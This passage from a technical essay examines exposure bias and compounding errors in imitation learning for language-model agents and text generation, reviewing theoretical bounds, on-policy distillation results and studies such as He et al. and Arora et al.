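Most agent benchmarks do not charge for each step. In the setting that Li and colleagues describe, for example, a verifier gives a coding agent 1 if its final patch passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, reworked Ross and Bagnell's proof for tasks like this. Only the last step can now incur a cost, so there is no sum over T steps of spoiled work. An agent that never departs from a successful expert succeeds, which means that its failure rate is at most its chance of departing at some point:

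failure rate ≤ ε₁ + … + ε_T = Tε

With ε = 0.001, the failure rate is at most 10% for 100 steps and 20% for 200. The worst-case failure rate therefore grows in proportion to task length, not its square. Li and colleagues cite the quadratic worst case as a reason to use DAgger for agents, but that worst case applies to the number of wrong actions, not to the success rate they report.

The learner may behave identically whether every step is scored or only success is. Losing 10 units out of 100 and failing 10% of the time are the same share of the maximum possible loss, and T² appears only because that maximum also grows with T when every step counts. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) covers both cases with a single bound of order RTε, where R is the most that a run can gain or lose in total. R is T when every step counts and 1 when only success does.

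This limits what exposure bias can explain. Until the learner first departs from the expert's behaviour, it is in the same states as the expert, so exposure bias cannot have affected it. After that, exposure bias can at worst make the run fail. If every departure is fatal, and the learner departs with the same probability ε at every step, its success rate follows the p^T curve, with p = 1 − ε measured on expert states. Exposure bias can lower an agent's success rate towards that curve by preventing recovery, but not below it. So if an agent fails more often than its rate of departures on expert states would predict, either something else must be causing some of the failures, or the measured rate is wrong for these tasks.

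As in the two-state model, we can't tell from a success curve that fits p^T whether an agent's mistakes were impossible to repair or the agent just failed to repair them. Practice at recovery could have saved most of the failed runs only if the mistakes were repairable.

The bound depends heavily on what counts as a mistake. The argument above counts every departure from the expert, including harmless ones such as opening an irrelevant file. Irpan and colleagues count only "catastrophic" actions, after which even the best possible agent would have no chance of success. This makes ε smaller and the bound more useful, though the bound needs an extra term if bad luck can also ruin a run. But an agent that has made no catastrophic mistake may still have left the expert states, and its risk of making one may be higher elsewhere. Suppose the risk is 0.1% per step on expert states, which would allow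 a 90% success rate over 100 steps. If an otherwise harmless detour near the start raised the risk to 1% for the rest of the task, the success rate would be about 37%. Exposure bias can therefore push the success rate below p^T if p is the chance of avoiding a catastrophic mistake at each step on expert states.

### Experts who vary their actions

Real experts are rarely deterministic. Two programmers will fix the same bug in different ways, and so will two runs of the same language model, because the choice of each token usually involves chance. Foster and colleagues note that comparing actions one by one doesn't work for such experts, because even a perfect copy would soon choose a different action from the expert and could have a large ε.

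The solution is to redefine ε_t as the total variation distance between the learner's and the expert's choices at step t, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of actions. This distance is zero if the learner is a perfect copy. We can also pair the learner's runs with the expert's so that, as long as they are in the same state, they choose the same action with probability 1 − ε_t. The earlier proofs then still work, so the extra cost is at most of order εT² when every step counts, and the extra failure rate is at most Tε when only success counts.

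With a stochastic expert, no one can point to a first mistake in the log, because exposure bias can begin with actions that the expert also takes sometimes. Suppose an expert skips running the tests at 1% of steps, and the learner skips them at 2%. Over 100 steps, 5% of the learner's runs contain five or more skips, compared with 0.3% of the expert's. The learner therefore ends up about fifteen times as often in code that has gone untested for long stretches, where the demonstrations give it little guidance.

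A small ε is also harder to learn when the expert is stochastic. One demonstration shows what a deterministic expert does in a given state, but it takes many to estimate how often a stochastic expert chooses each action. Foster and colleagues show that with n demonstrations, the learner's shortfall can shrink in proportion to 1/n if the expert is deterministic, but in general only in proportion to 1/√n if the expert is stochastic. Halving the shortfall with a stochastic expert then takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. They also prove that, under some conditions, the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the horizon.

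## When does theory say that imitation is enough?

The number of demonstrations can stay the same as tasks get longer because teacher forcing already compares whole runs, even though it scores one step at a time. The argument uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the learner's choices are from the expert's. Each action the expert chooses has a ratio, which is the expert's probability of choosing it divided by the learner's. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, and it is zero for a perfect copy.

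We can do the same for whole runs. The probability of a run is a product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the environment's responses. A command produces the same output whoever types it, so the responses cancel when we divide, and the logarithm turns the rest of the product into a sum:

KL over whole runs = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T

This is the chain rule for KL divergence, where d_t is the divergence at step t, averaged over the states the expert reaches at that step. Teacher forcing minimises this sum plus a constant that reflects the expert's own randomness. So a learner trained one step at a time is also learning to produce whole runs like the expert's.

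States that only the learner reaches don't appear in the sum. A cloned agent may be hopeless in them, but if the sum is small enough, it hardly ever gets there. Pinsker's inequality tells us how small the sum has to be:

gap in success rate ≤ √(KL/2)

A divergence of 0.00001 per step adds up to 0.01 over 1,000 steps, so the learner's success rate is at most √0.005, or about 7 points, below the expert's. At 0.001 per step, the total is 1 and the bound is 71 points, which says little. (If the expert is deterministic, the gap is at most 1 − e^(−KL), which gives 1 point and 63 points.)

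Adding up the chances of departing from the expert at each step can greatly overstate how much the learner's runs differ from the expert's. Suppose the expert picks between two commands with equal probability, and the learner picks the first one 50.22% of the time. The total variation distance at each step is 0.0022, so over 1,000 steps the bound Tε comes to 2.2, or 220%. But the KL divergence at each step is only about 0.00001. By the chain rule, it adds up to about 0.01 over the whole run, so the two sets of runs are hard to tell apart.

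Still, 0.00001 per step is a demanding standard. The chain rule also applies to the tokens within an action, so if each action has 100 tokens, the standard allows a divergence of only 0.0000001 per token. The divergence also counts differences that don't affect success, such as wording, so a large divergence doesn't show that imitation has failed. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student trained on its output. On competition maths problems, the difference in the lengths of their answers alone implied a total variation distance of at least 30%, but the student's accuracy was only 5.5 points lower.

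Developers also change the loss in ways that break the equality. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, divides the fine-tuning loss for each response by the number of tokens in it. If the expert is equally likely to begin a response of 10 tokens or one of 100, each token of the short response counts ten times as much as a token of the long one. The learner with the lowest loss then begins the short response 91% of the time.

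### Why the number of steps can drop out

Foster and colleagues turned the whole-run view into a guarantee for behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also the standard loss for language models. Suppose the learner picks its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, from a finite set Π that contains the expert's policy. Given n demonstrations, it picks the policy under which the recorded runs are most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ,

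D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies in the set and D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's runs and the learner's. To compute D², take the square roots of the probabilities that the two assign to each possible run, square the difference, and add up the results. D² is 0 if the two always assign the same probabilities and 2 if they have no run in common. If the expert is deterministic, then

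loss ≤ 4R × D²

where R is again the most that a run can gain or lose in total. Together, the two results bound the loss by 8R ln(|Π|/δ)/n, and the task length T has disappeared.

The dependence on T disappears because each demonstration tests a policy over a whole run. A policy that would depart from a deterministic expert somewhere in 5% of runs contradicts about one demonstration in twenty, whether the runs have ten steps or ten thousand. The chance that it matches all 100 of 100 demonstrations is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. The term ln|Π| appears because a larger set of policies has more bad ones that could match every demonstration by luck. The older analysis estimated an error rate per step and multiplied it by T, which overestimates the error on long tasks.

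T comes back if the learner has to learn a separate rule for each step. These are the rates for deterministic experts, up to constants:

| What counts | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Only success (R = 1) | ln\|Π\| / n | T × ln\|Π_t\| / n |
| Every step (R = T) | T × ln\|Π\| / n | T² × ln\|Π_t\| / n |

Here Π_t is the largest set of rules available for any single step. The quadratic lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues belongs in the bottom right cell, because their expert may follow a different rule at every step, so learning the rule for step 12 doesn't help the learner at step 60. A language model uses the same parameters at every step, so it belongs in the left column.

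Asking the expert for help during training also cannot improve on the left column in general. Foster and colleagues constructed a task with two states and two actions in which every method, online or offline, loses at least on the order of T/n when every step counts, even though the expert could limit the loss from any mistake to 1.

"In general" means that no online method does better than offline learning for every set of policies, but for some sets online help makes a large difference. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, the expert's behaviour at the first of two steps is extremely complicated. An offline learner has to copy it, whereas DAgger can ignore it and learn to fix the consequences at the second step. In another example, a state that the expert never visits would reveal which policy the expert follows. A learner that deliberately visits that state learns the policy almost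 at once, but DAgger doesn't seek it out.

### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with imitators that started from random weights but had the same architecture as the expert, so they could in principle match it exactly. They varied the length of the runs from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that longer runs weren't worth more. In Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, the imitator's shortfall hardly changed with length. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, it shrank a little, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

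In the language experiment, a small transformer had to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. Here the shortfall did grow with the number of symbols the model had to produce. Foster and colleagues argue that this doesn't contradict their theory, because longer strings need a more complex policy, which makes ln|Π| larger. They show that a measure of complexity based on the size of the expert's weights also grew with length. This explanation is reasonable, but the measure is a rough proxy, and the experiment doesn't separate growing complexity from exposure bias.

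Agents on long tasks resemble the bracket model more than the walking figure, which does much the same thing at step 500 as at step 50. A 500-step coding task usually requires the agent to keep track of more files than a 50-step task, and often to know more. So imitation may need more demonstrations for longer tasks even if the theory is right.

### Do language agents meet the conditions?

The condition on rewards is the easiest to meet, because R is 1 on any task that only succeeds or fails.

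Language models are rarely deterministic experts. On tasks that only succeed or fail, an expert's randomness slows learning, but the number of demonstrations needed still doesn't depend on the number of steps, T. If every step contributes to the score, that number can grow with T², and online help from the expert doesn't change this in the worst case.

It is harder to say whether agents have enough data. Marathoner's student had 9 billion parameters. If we count every setting of those parameters, at 16 bits each, as a separate policy, ln|Π| is about 100 billion, and Foster and colleagues' bound would require about 800 billion demonstrations just to rule out complete failure. That count is far too pessimistic, since fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and can probably reach only a small fraction of those settings. The theory predicts how the need for data changes with task length, but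 it gives little indication of how many demonstrations a real agent needs.

The demonstrations also have to be as long as the tasks, because a policy can't be tested on steps they don't include. The guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of tasks either. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared training a student model on its own data with training it on another model's data, and kept the rest of the pipeline the same. Training on the student's own data consistently helped on harder variants of Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

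The remaining assumption is that the learner can represent the expert, meaning that some setting of its parameters would reproduce the expert's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues ensured this by training a model with reinforcement learning and then training the original model to imitate the improved version. On Countdown and on maths problems, fine-tuning on the expert's answers was enough to match the expert's accuracy. On-policy distillation from the same expert gave no higher accuracy and was no faster to train. The students had to continue from their own tokens when tested, so exposure bias could have lowered their accuracy, but no such drop appeared. These tasks called for single answers and had no environment that a mistake could damage, so the result may not carry over to agents that run commands.

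*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found that training on the teacher's output came within one point of on-policy distillation when teacher and student shared the same base model. The difference rose to 28.4 points in the most extreme case of a weak model teaching a stronger one. The student's capacity is unlikely to explain that difference, because a large student can presumably represent a small teacher. A student trained to copy everything the teacher writes probably copies its weaknesses too.

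### An expert beyond the learner's reach

Imitation may not be enough when a small student learns from a strong teacher. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on solutions by the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, it fell well short of the teacher's accuracy of over 95% on school maths problems. Some shortfall is inevitable if the student is less capable, but teacher forcing may not even find the best policy the student could have.

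Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, any departure from the expert is fatal, and training has to choose between two policies. Policy A copies the expert perfectly on 99% of tasks. The other 1% use a programming language it can't handle, and there it gives the expert's action a probability of only 10% at each step. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 99% at every step of every task. The average loss per run is

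- for A: 0.01 × 1,000 × ln(1/0.1) = 23
- for B: 1,000 × ln(1/0.99) = 10

Teacher forcing selects policy B, even though policy A succeeds on 99% of tasks and B on only 0.004%. This problem arises only when the learner can't represent the expert, because a third policy that matched the expert everywhere would have zero loss, and training would select it.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that next-token prediction can, in general, settle on a policy whose squared Hellinger distance from the expert is of order ε²T, even if some available policy is within ε². With ε² = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the chosen policy could have almost nothing in common with the expert.

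More data doesn't help, and changing the loss helps only partly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that any method that adds up a loss for each step, including some online methods, can do worse by a factor of T. The example in their proof is extreme because the best available policy is at a distance of only 2^(−T), so a factor of T makes no practical difference. An estimator that compares the probabilities of whole runs avoids the factor, but it is impractical to compute. For a simple class of language models, they also prove that no efficient algorithm can do much better than next-token prediction, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

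Rohatgi and colleagues treat "error amplification" and "exposure bias" as synonyms, but policy B doesn't have exposure bias in the strict sense, because it makes its fatal errors at a constant rate in states the expert ordinarily visits. Imitation training can therefore produce failure that grows with task length even when unfamiliar states aren't the cause.

Imitation can fail even on a one-step task if the student can't do what the expert does. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a task where the expert is perfect and the student could learn a perfect policy, but the expert almost always gives an answer that the student can't produce. For example, the expert might solve a problem by a shortcut that is too hard for the student, and write out the longer solution only once in 1,000 demonstrations. The student would then need thousands of demonstrations to learn the longer solution. With on-policy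 distillation, the student can try the longer solution itself and find out how much probability the expert assigns to it.

A one-step task has no later states, so exposure bias can't explain the imitator's failures there. This weakens the common argument that when on-policy distillation beats fine-tuning for a small student, it does so because the student has practised in the states its own actions lead to. The student may instead benefit from getting feedback on answers it is able to give.

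The feedback has to be good, though. Zhang and colleagues show that on-policy distillation works if the teacher rates correct answers above incorrect ones among those the student can produce. They distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same student. One raised its accuracy on competition problems from 25.0% to 32.8%, and the other only to 27.1%.

Limited capacity and exposure bias can be connected in tasks with many steps. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) study learners that can represent the expert's value function but not its policy. The value function gives the expected reward after each action if the expert takes over from there. An expert may alternate between equally good commands in a complicated pattern, but the learner doesn't have to reproduce the pattern if it has learned that the commands are equally good. Viano and colleagues'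 algorithm learns this by querying the expert for its actions in states the learner reaches. In simulated control tasks, the algorithm outperformed behaviour cloning and DAgger, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

They also prove that recorded demonstrations aren't enough to gain this advantage without stronger assumptions. A learner that earns as much reward as the expert by taking different actions also visits different states, which the demonstrations may not cover. So a small model that has to replace the expert's shortcut with a longer route will enter unfamiliar states even if it makes no mistakes.

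### Better than the demonstrations

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, doubt that representability is the full explanation. They cite reports that on-policy distillation beats fine-tuning even when teacher and student share an architecture. These reports conflict with Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues propose noise as an alternative explanation. In their model, the expert who supplies the data acts randomly with probability η at each step, and the learner has to do as well as the expert would without these random actions.

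The number of demonstrations that an offline learner needs can then grow in proportion to (1 − η)^(−T). With a slip rate of 1%, only one run in about 23,000 gets through 1,000 steps without a slip. In the worst case, every other run leaves the path a perfect expert would take and provides no data on the rest of it. A learner that managed to filter out the slips would then suffer from exposure bias because it performs better than the expert it learned from, and so spends most of its time in states that hardly any demonstration reached. If the learner can instead ask the noisy expert what to do in the states the learner itself reaches, the number of runs it needs grows at most roughly as the square of T.

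In one experiment, a small model was trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 with its intermediate results written out. The expert had a 20% chance of error at each token, and after its first error it wrote only random tokens. The model reached perfect accuracy with Sriraman and colleagues' online method but learned nothing from fine-tuning or standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million queries to the expert.

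Real demonstrations are seldom this bad. Developers often keep only runs that pass the tests, as Marathoner's developers did, which removes the fatal slips. The remaining slips are ones the expert repaired, and they may help an agent more than they hurt it, because they show it how to recover. The exponential growth also applies only if the goal is to match a flawless expert. Foster and colleagues' result still covers an agent that only has to match the expert that produced the data.

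### Three regimes, and the agents in them

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts imitation problems by whether the learner can represent the expert and whether the expert's demonstrations cover the states the learner will reach. In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert, and enough data removes the error. In the hard regime, the learner can't represent the expert and also reaches states the expert never visits. Errors can then compound quadratically unless the learner can keep asking the expert for help.

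Between the two lies what they call the Goldilocks regime, in which the learner can't represent the expert but the expert occasionally visits every state that the learner does. If the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert, then

extra cost ≤ the smaller of TCuε and T²ε

where ε is the error rate on expert states and u is the recoverability term. With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 2, the quadratic bound is 10. If C is 5, the other bound is 1.

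Spencer and colleagues show that in this regime the learner doesn't need more help from the expert. It can run in a simulator to find out which states it tends to reach, and training can then give more weight to the demonstrations that cover those states. This method suits coding agents because they can practise in disposable copies of a repository.

The remaining errors can do serious harm even when they are few. Spencer and colleagues describe a self-driving car that learns to predict braking from whether it was braking a moment ago. This works almost perfectly on a person's recorded drives, but once the car brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. They also found that commonly used benchmarks were in the easy regime, where plain behaviour cloning did very well. Success on such benchmarks, and on Walker2d with an imitator built to match its expert, is therefore weak evidence that imitation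 is enough in harder cases.

For language agents, "visiting the same state" can't mean having the same prefix, since almost every long prefix is new and C would be infinite. We have to group states into kinds, such as "the tests still fail after an edit that looks right". If 1% of the expert's states and 20% of the agent's are of this kind, C is at least 20. On that reading, agents fall roughly into these regimes:

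| Agent | Can it represent the expert? | Do the demonstrations cover its mistakes? | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model copying a version of itself that had reinforcement learning | yes | hardly matters, given enough data | easy |
| A small model copying a much stronger one, with wrong turns and repairs left in | probably not | some of them | Goldilocks |
| A small model copying only the stronger model's flawless runs | probably not | few or none | hard |
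| A model copying people who know things that its prefix leaves out | no, whatever its size | depends on the recordings | Goldilocks or hard |

In practice, the most important case is a small model that copies a much stronger teacher, and the teacher's strength can be a problem. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), small students often learn more from the shorter reasoning of a smaller teacher than from the long reasoning of a strong one. A stronger teacher also makes fewer of the mistakes the student will make, so its demonstrations contain fewer examples of how to repair them. Choosing a weaker teacher, or keeping runs in which the teacher went wrong and recovered, could move such an agent from the hard regime towards the Goldilocks one without on-policy training.

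## Was exposure bias overstated in text generation?

Exposure bias was probably overstated for ordinary open-ended text, at least in its original form, in which each mistake makes the next one more likely until the text becomes incoherent. Researchers proposed remedies for years before many of them tried to measure the harm. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He et al., 2021) did measure it, and a preprint of the paper concluded that exposure bias "could be an overestimated problem". The abstract of the published version omits that phrase, but the measurements still suggest the same conclusion.

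### Swapping the prefix

A language model with exposure bias should write better after a real prefix than after one it wrote itself. He et al. tested this with a 16-layer Transformer-XL trained by teacher forcing on Wikipedia articles. They gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by either the article's next 100 tokens or 100 tokens the model had generated, and let it continue. They saw no noticeable difference in the quality of the continuations. The model wrote fairly good sentences even after real text with its words shuffled, and its output still had some basic grammar after completely random words.

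They then defined two ratios to measure the difference. EB-M compares the quality or diversity of 20-token continuations:

EB-M = score after real prefixes / score after the model's own prefixes

One of the scores is BLEU, which here measures overlap with a large sample of real text. An EB-M of 1.01 means that real prefixes improve the score by 1%. This ratio ignores whether a continuation fits its prefix. It may also understate the effect, because after the first new token the model is continuing from its own words in both cases. EB-C avoids these problems by looking only at the next word:

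EB-C = D(own prefixes) / D(real prefixes)

D is the average distance between the model's probabilities for the next word and the correct ones. Nobody knows the correct probabilities for human text, so He and colleagues used the output of a 16-layer model as the "real" text and trained a 4-layer model on it. The larger model's probabilities are then correct by definition.

| Ratio | 20-token prefix | 40 | 60 | 100 |
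|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-M, BLEU | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| EB-M, diversity (backward BLEU) | 1.002 | 1.005 | 1.008 | 1.010 |
| EB-C, Jensen–Shannon distance | 1.019 | 1.013 | 1.011 | 1.009 |
| Shuffled prefixes instead of own, BLEU | 1.059 | 1.082 | 1.102 | 1.112 |
| Shuffled prefixes instead of own, Jensen–Shannon | 1.885 | 1.869 | 1.886 | 1.926 |

The model's own prefixes made its output at most about 3% worse, and usually 1% or less. The diversity ratio rose slightly with length, but the other ratios didn't. Shuffled prefixes did far more damage, so the ratios can detect a harmful prefix.

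Human raters also found little difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they gave continuations of 60-token prefixes an average quality score of 3.61 when the prefix was real text and 3.59 when the model had written it. Across all prefix lengths, the gap was about 1% for quality and 3% for consistency with the prefix. Some of the consistency gap is probably because a muddled prefix is harder to continue consistently.

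He et al. attribute the small effect to self-recovery. They gave the model a shuffled or corrupted prefix, let it write for a while, and then scored the next stretch of text. The damage shrank as the model wrote more, although exposure bias is usually expected to make it grow.

They also doubt that teacher forcing could produce a large EB-C. Suppose real texts have two letters, each A or B, and all four combinations are equally common. A model that begins with A 90% of the time, follows it with another A 90% of the time, and matches the real frequencies after B has an EB-C of 1.8. They consider such a model unlikely, because a model that predicts badly after A presumably saw A rarely in training and should rarely write it. This argument is convincing for two-letter texts but less so for long ones, where a model can give a little probability to each of a vast number of mistakes. Each mistake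 would be rare, but the model could still make one of them most of the time.

The model's recovery is also rather limited. One prompt was the beginning of an article about Frank Headlam, an Air Vice Marshal born in 1914. Continuing from its own prefix, the model wrote that he became chief flying instructor at "Moth City" and flew both jets and Japanese Zero fighters in the weeks after the war. This reads like Wikipedia, which raises its BLEU score. The raters judged whether a text was grammatical, informative and logical, and they had no particular reason to check its facts.

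### Errors over 500 tokens

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to the opposite conclusion by applying the theory of imitation learning to text. They measured the loss at each token by the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and those of an oracle, a second model that stands in for a human writer. Let ε be the average loss per token on human prefixes, and R the total loss over l tokens when the model continues from its own output. If its own prefixes did no harm, R would equal lε, so they define

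excess error = (R − lε) / (lε) × 100%

The model was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and the oracle was a GPT-2 with additional training on Wikipedia. From 20,000 Wikipedia prompts of 50 tokens each, the model wrote texts of up to 512 tokens. The excess grew roughly in proportion to length, which means that the total loss grew almost with the square of it. The size of the excess depended on how the software picked each token:

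| Method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (keep the five most probable partial texts) | 70% | 81% |
| Greedy (always take the most probable token) | 61% | 90% |
| Top-p (sample from the likeliest tokens that make up 94% of the probability) | 49% | 22% |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Top-k (sample from the 100 most probable tokens) | 35% | 17% |
| Sampling with flattened probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 16% |
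| Human text | – | 3% |

(A graph in the same paper shows an excess above 70% for greedy decoding.) An excess of 61% means the average loss per token was 1.61 times as high on the model's own prefixes as on human ones. The quadratic worst case from imitation learning would allow a factor of about 500. So the curve has the shape the theory predicts, but the increase in loss was a tiny fraction of what the bound permits.

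Arora and colleagues also found that perplexity, the standard test of a language model, does not capture the excess. Perplexity measures predictions on human prefixes. Its logarithm had a correlation of 0.9997 with ε across text lengths, but its correlation with the loss per token on the model's own prefixes was only 0.40. This is a reason not to rely on low prediction error on held-out demonstrations when evaluating agents.

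### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ most obviously in how they choose tokens. He and colleagues mostly used plain sampling, whereas the largest effects in Arora and colleagues' study come from greedy decoding and beam search. Greedy text would look unlike human text even if the model's probabilities were perfect, because people don't always choose the most predictable word. Arora and colleagues argue that the method of choosing tokens leaves ε unchanged, so the differences in repetition must come from accumulated error rather than model quality. To support that conclusion, they would have needed to decode the oracle greedily and check whether it repeats itself too. Their metric can't show this, because the oracle's loss is zero by construction. Beam search also has more excess error than greedy decoding but less repetition, so the two measures don't always rise together.

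Length explains only part of the disagreement. Plain sampling had an excess of 39% over about 500 tokens. If that excess grew linearly, it would be about 8% over the first 100 tokens and 16% at the hundredth token, where He and colleagues found about 1%.

The two studies also use different measures. KL divergence has no upper limit, and it rises sharply when a model gives almost no probability to a plausible word. He and colleagues used two bounded distances, and even these gave different results. At 20 tokens, shuffled prefixes raised the total variation distance by 55% and the Jensen–Shannon distance by about 90%.

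The oracles differ too. He and colleagues trained their small model on the oracle's own output, while Arora and colleagues' oracle had additional training on Wikipedia that GPT-2 lacked. A long human-written prefix makes it obvious that the text is an encyclopedia article. When GPT-2 continues from its own text instead, it may drift towards another kind of web page, and the oracle's predictions would then diverge from GPT-2's even if the page were a good one. This change of genre could account for some of the excess.

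He and colleagues' experiment is better controlled, but it stops at 100 tokens. Some further evidence of a loss comes from longer texts. In *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020), human ratings of models with ordinary training fell considerably for long outputs, although the models' predictions after correct prefixes were about equally accurate at every position. The paper attributes the drop to exposure bias. But He and colleagues warn against this kind of comparison on tasks with a single reference answer, because a correct prefix also reveals part of that answer. Asked what it did yesterday, a model might answer "I went to school" when the reference is "I watched a movie". Given "I watched", it has a much better chance of guessing the rest.

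### Loops

Greedy decoding does fail badly. In *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, Chiang and Chen (2021) had GPT-2 continue 50-token openings of web pages. About 93% of the greedy texts ended in a loop, repeating the same words over and over, compared with under 1% for each of the sampling methods.

They reasoned that if exposure bias causes the loops, the model must make mistakes before a loop starts, and those mistakes must lead it into states unlike those it reaches on real text. They compared 50 pairs of real and generated passages from before the loop and could tell which was generated in 78% of cases. They also compared GPT-2's internal activations on its own text with its activations on real text. Under greedy decoding, the number of real-text activations similar to the generated ones fell rapidly as the text went on, so GPT-2 was moving into unfamiliar states. Under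 sampling, the number fell only slightly.

Once a model starts repeating itself, it becomes more likely to continue. Chiang and Chen took the first sentences of articles, inserted them one to three times after unrelated text, and let GPT-2 continue. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the sentence and the continuation rose from 0.15 after one occurrence to 0.49 after three. People wrote these sentences and nothing was wrong with them, so repetition can lead the model to copy even a good sentence. This looks more like the model continuing a pattern, which is related to self-conditioning, than like a failure caused by unfamiliar text. But a text that contains the same sentence three times is also unfamiliar, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Chiang and Chen claim only that exposure bias is likely to be part of the cause.

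### "Do not drive or use machines"

Exposure bias may do more harm when the task is unfamiliar. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained models to translate German medical texts into English and tested them on IT texts, laws, the Koran and subtitles. On medical texts, 1–2% of the translations were hallucinations, meaning fluent English unrelated to the German, compared with about a third on the other texts. One hallucination was "Do not drive or use machines", for a Koran verse that means "So hearken not to those who deny".

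Wang and Sennrich compared teacher forcing with Minimum Risk Training, in which the model generates several translations and training favours those with higher BLEU scores. In their best setup, BLEU barely changed on medical texts, going from 58.9 to 58.8. On unfamiliar texts, BLEU rose from 11.2 to 12.0 and hallucinations fell from 33% to 26%.

They then compared the probabilities that the teacher-forced model gave, token by token, to the correct translation of an unfamiliar sentence and to a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation was more probable for the first few tokens. After that the two were about equally probable, even though the random sentence was unrelated to the German. So once a translation has started wrongly, the model barely penalizes it for continuing. Searching harder for the most probable translation increased hallucinations from 27% with greedy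 decoding to 39% with a beam of 50.

The prefix "Do not drive or" is familiar to a model trained on medical texts, but its pairing with an unrelated German sentence is new. Under teacher forcing, the prefix is always a correct translation so far, so the model can learn to rely on it more than on the source. An agent could rely on its log in the same way and, after editing the wrong tax.py, continue as though the edit were correct. Minimum Risk Training seems to reduce this reliance, but it also replaces the prediction of single tokens with a score for the whole sentence, so training on the model's own outputs may not account for all of the improvement.

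### Remedies with a mixed record

If exposure bias had been the main cause of bad text, removing it should have helped a lot. Scheduled sampling, Bengio and colleagues' coin-flip method, contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image captioning contest. But Huszár (2015) proved in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that scheduled sampling can teach a model the wrong probabilities even with unlimited data.

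Suppose half of all texts are "hot tea" and the other half "cold beer". When the method replaces "cold" with the model's prediction, "hot", the training target is still "beer". Ranzato and colleagues also noticed this flaw. If the method replaces the first word half of the time, the best model under this objective writes "beer" after "hot" in a quarter of cases. If it always replaces the first word, the best model ignores that word. This fits Bengio and colleagues' own finding that captions became very poor when they trained only on the model's predictions from the start. Huszár suspected that the successful version improved results partly because training stopped before it converged.

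*Professor Forcing* (2016) notes that scheduled sampling is closely related to DAgger. But DAgger uses an expert, who would see "hot" and supply "tea" as the next word. Ordinary text data include no such expert. Agents are easier to help in this one respect, because a stronger model can often work out the next action from the current state. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) cites another objection, that scheduled sampling gives the model too little information to distinguish a local error from one that spreads.

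Huszár also offered a rival explanation for poor samples. Teacher forcing penalises a model heavily for giving too little probability to text people write, but only lightly for giving some probability to nonsense. A model too limited to fit the data exactly will therefore spread its probability too widely and sometimes write things nobody would. It can do this even after a good prefix, so poor samples alone are not evidence of exposure bias.

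Text GANs (generative adversarial networks) went further by removing the mismatch. One network generates text, a second learns to tell it from real text, and the first is trained to produce text that the second classifies as real. The first network continues from its own output throughout training, as it does in use. But *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) found that models with ordinary training reliably beat the GANs when compared on both quality and diversity. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap with ScratchGAN, which gave up some local consistency for slightly better global consistency.

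He and colleagues measured ScratchGAN's EB-C and found it mostly below 1, so the model did better on its own prefixes than on real ones. Although it had no exposure bias by this measure, it still wrote worse text overall than a model with ordinary training. Low exposure bias therefore doesn't guarantee quality. A model that ignores its prefix and picks each word by its overall frequency also has no exposure bias. The comparison doesn't prove that exposure bias was harmless, because adversarial training may have hurt the text more than removing exposure bias helped it.

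### A wrong choice on a correct prefix

Teacher forcing has a different fault that is easy to mistake for exposure bias. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that arguments about growing errors rely on the assumption that the model has learned to predict the next token accurately after correct prefixes. They designed a simple task in which a model trained with teacher forcing fails to learn this.

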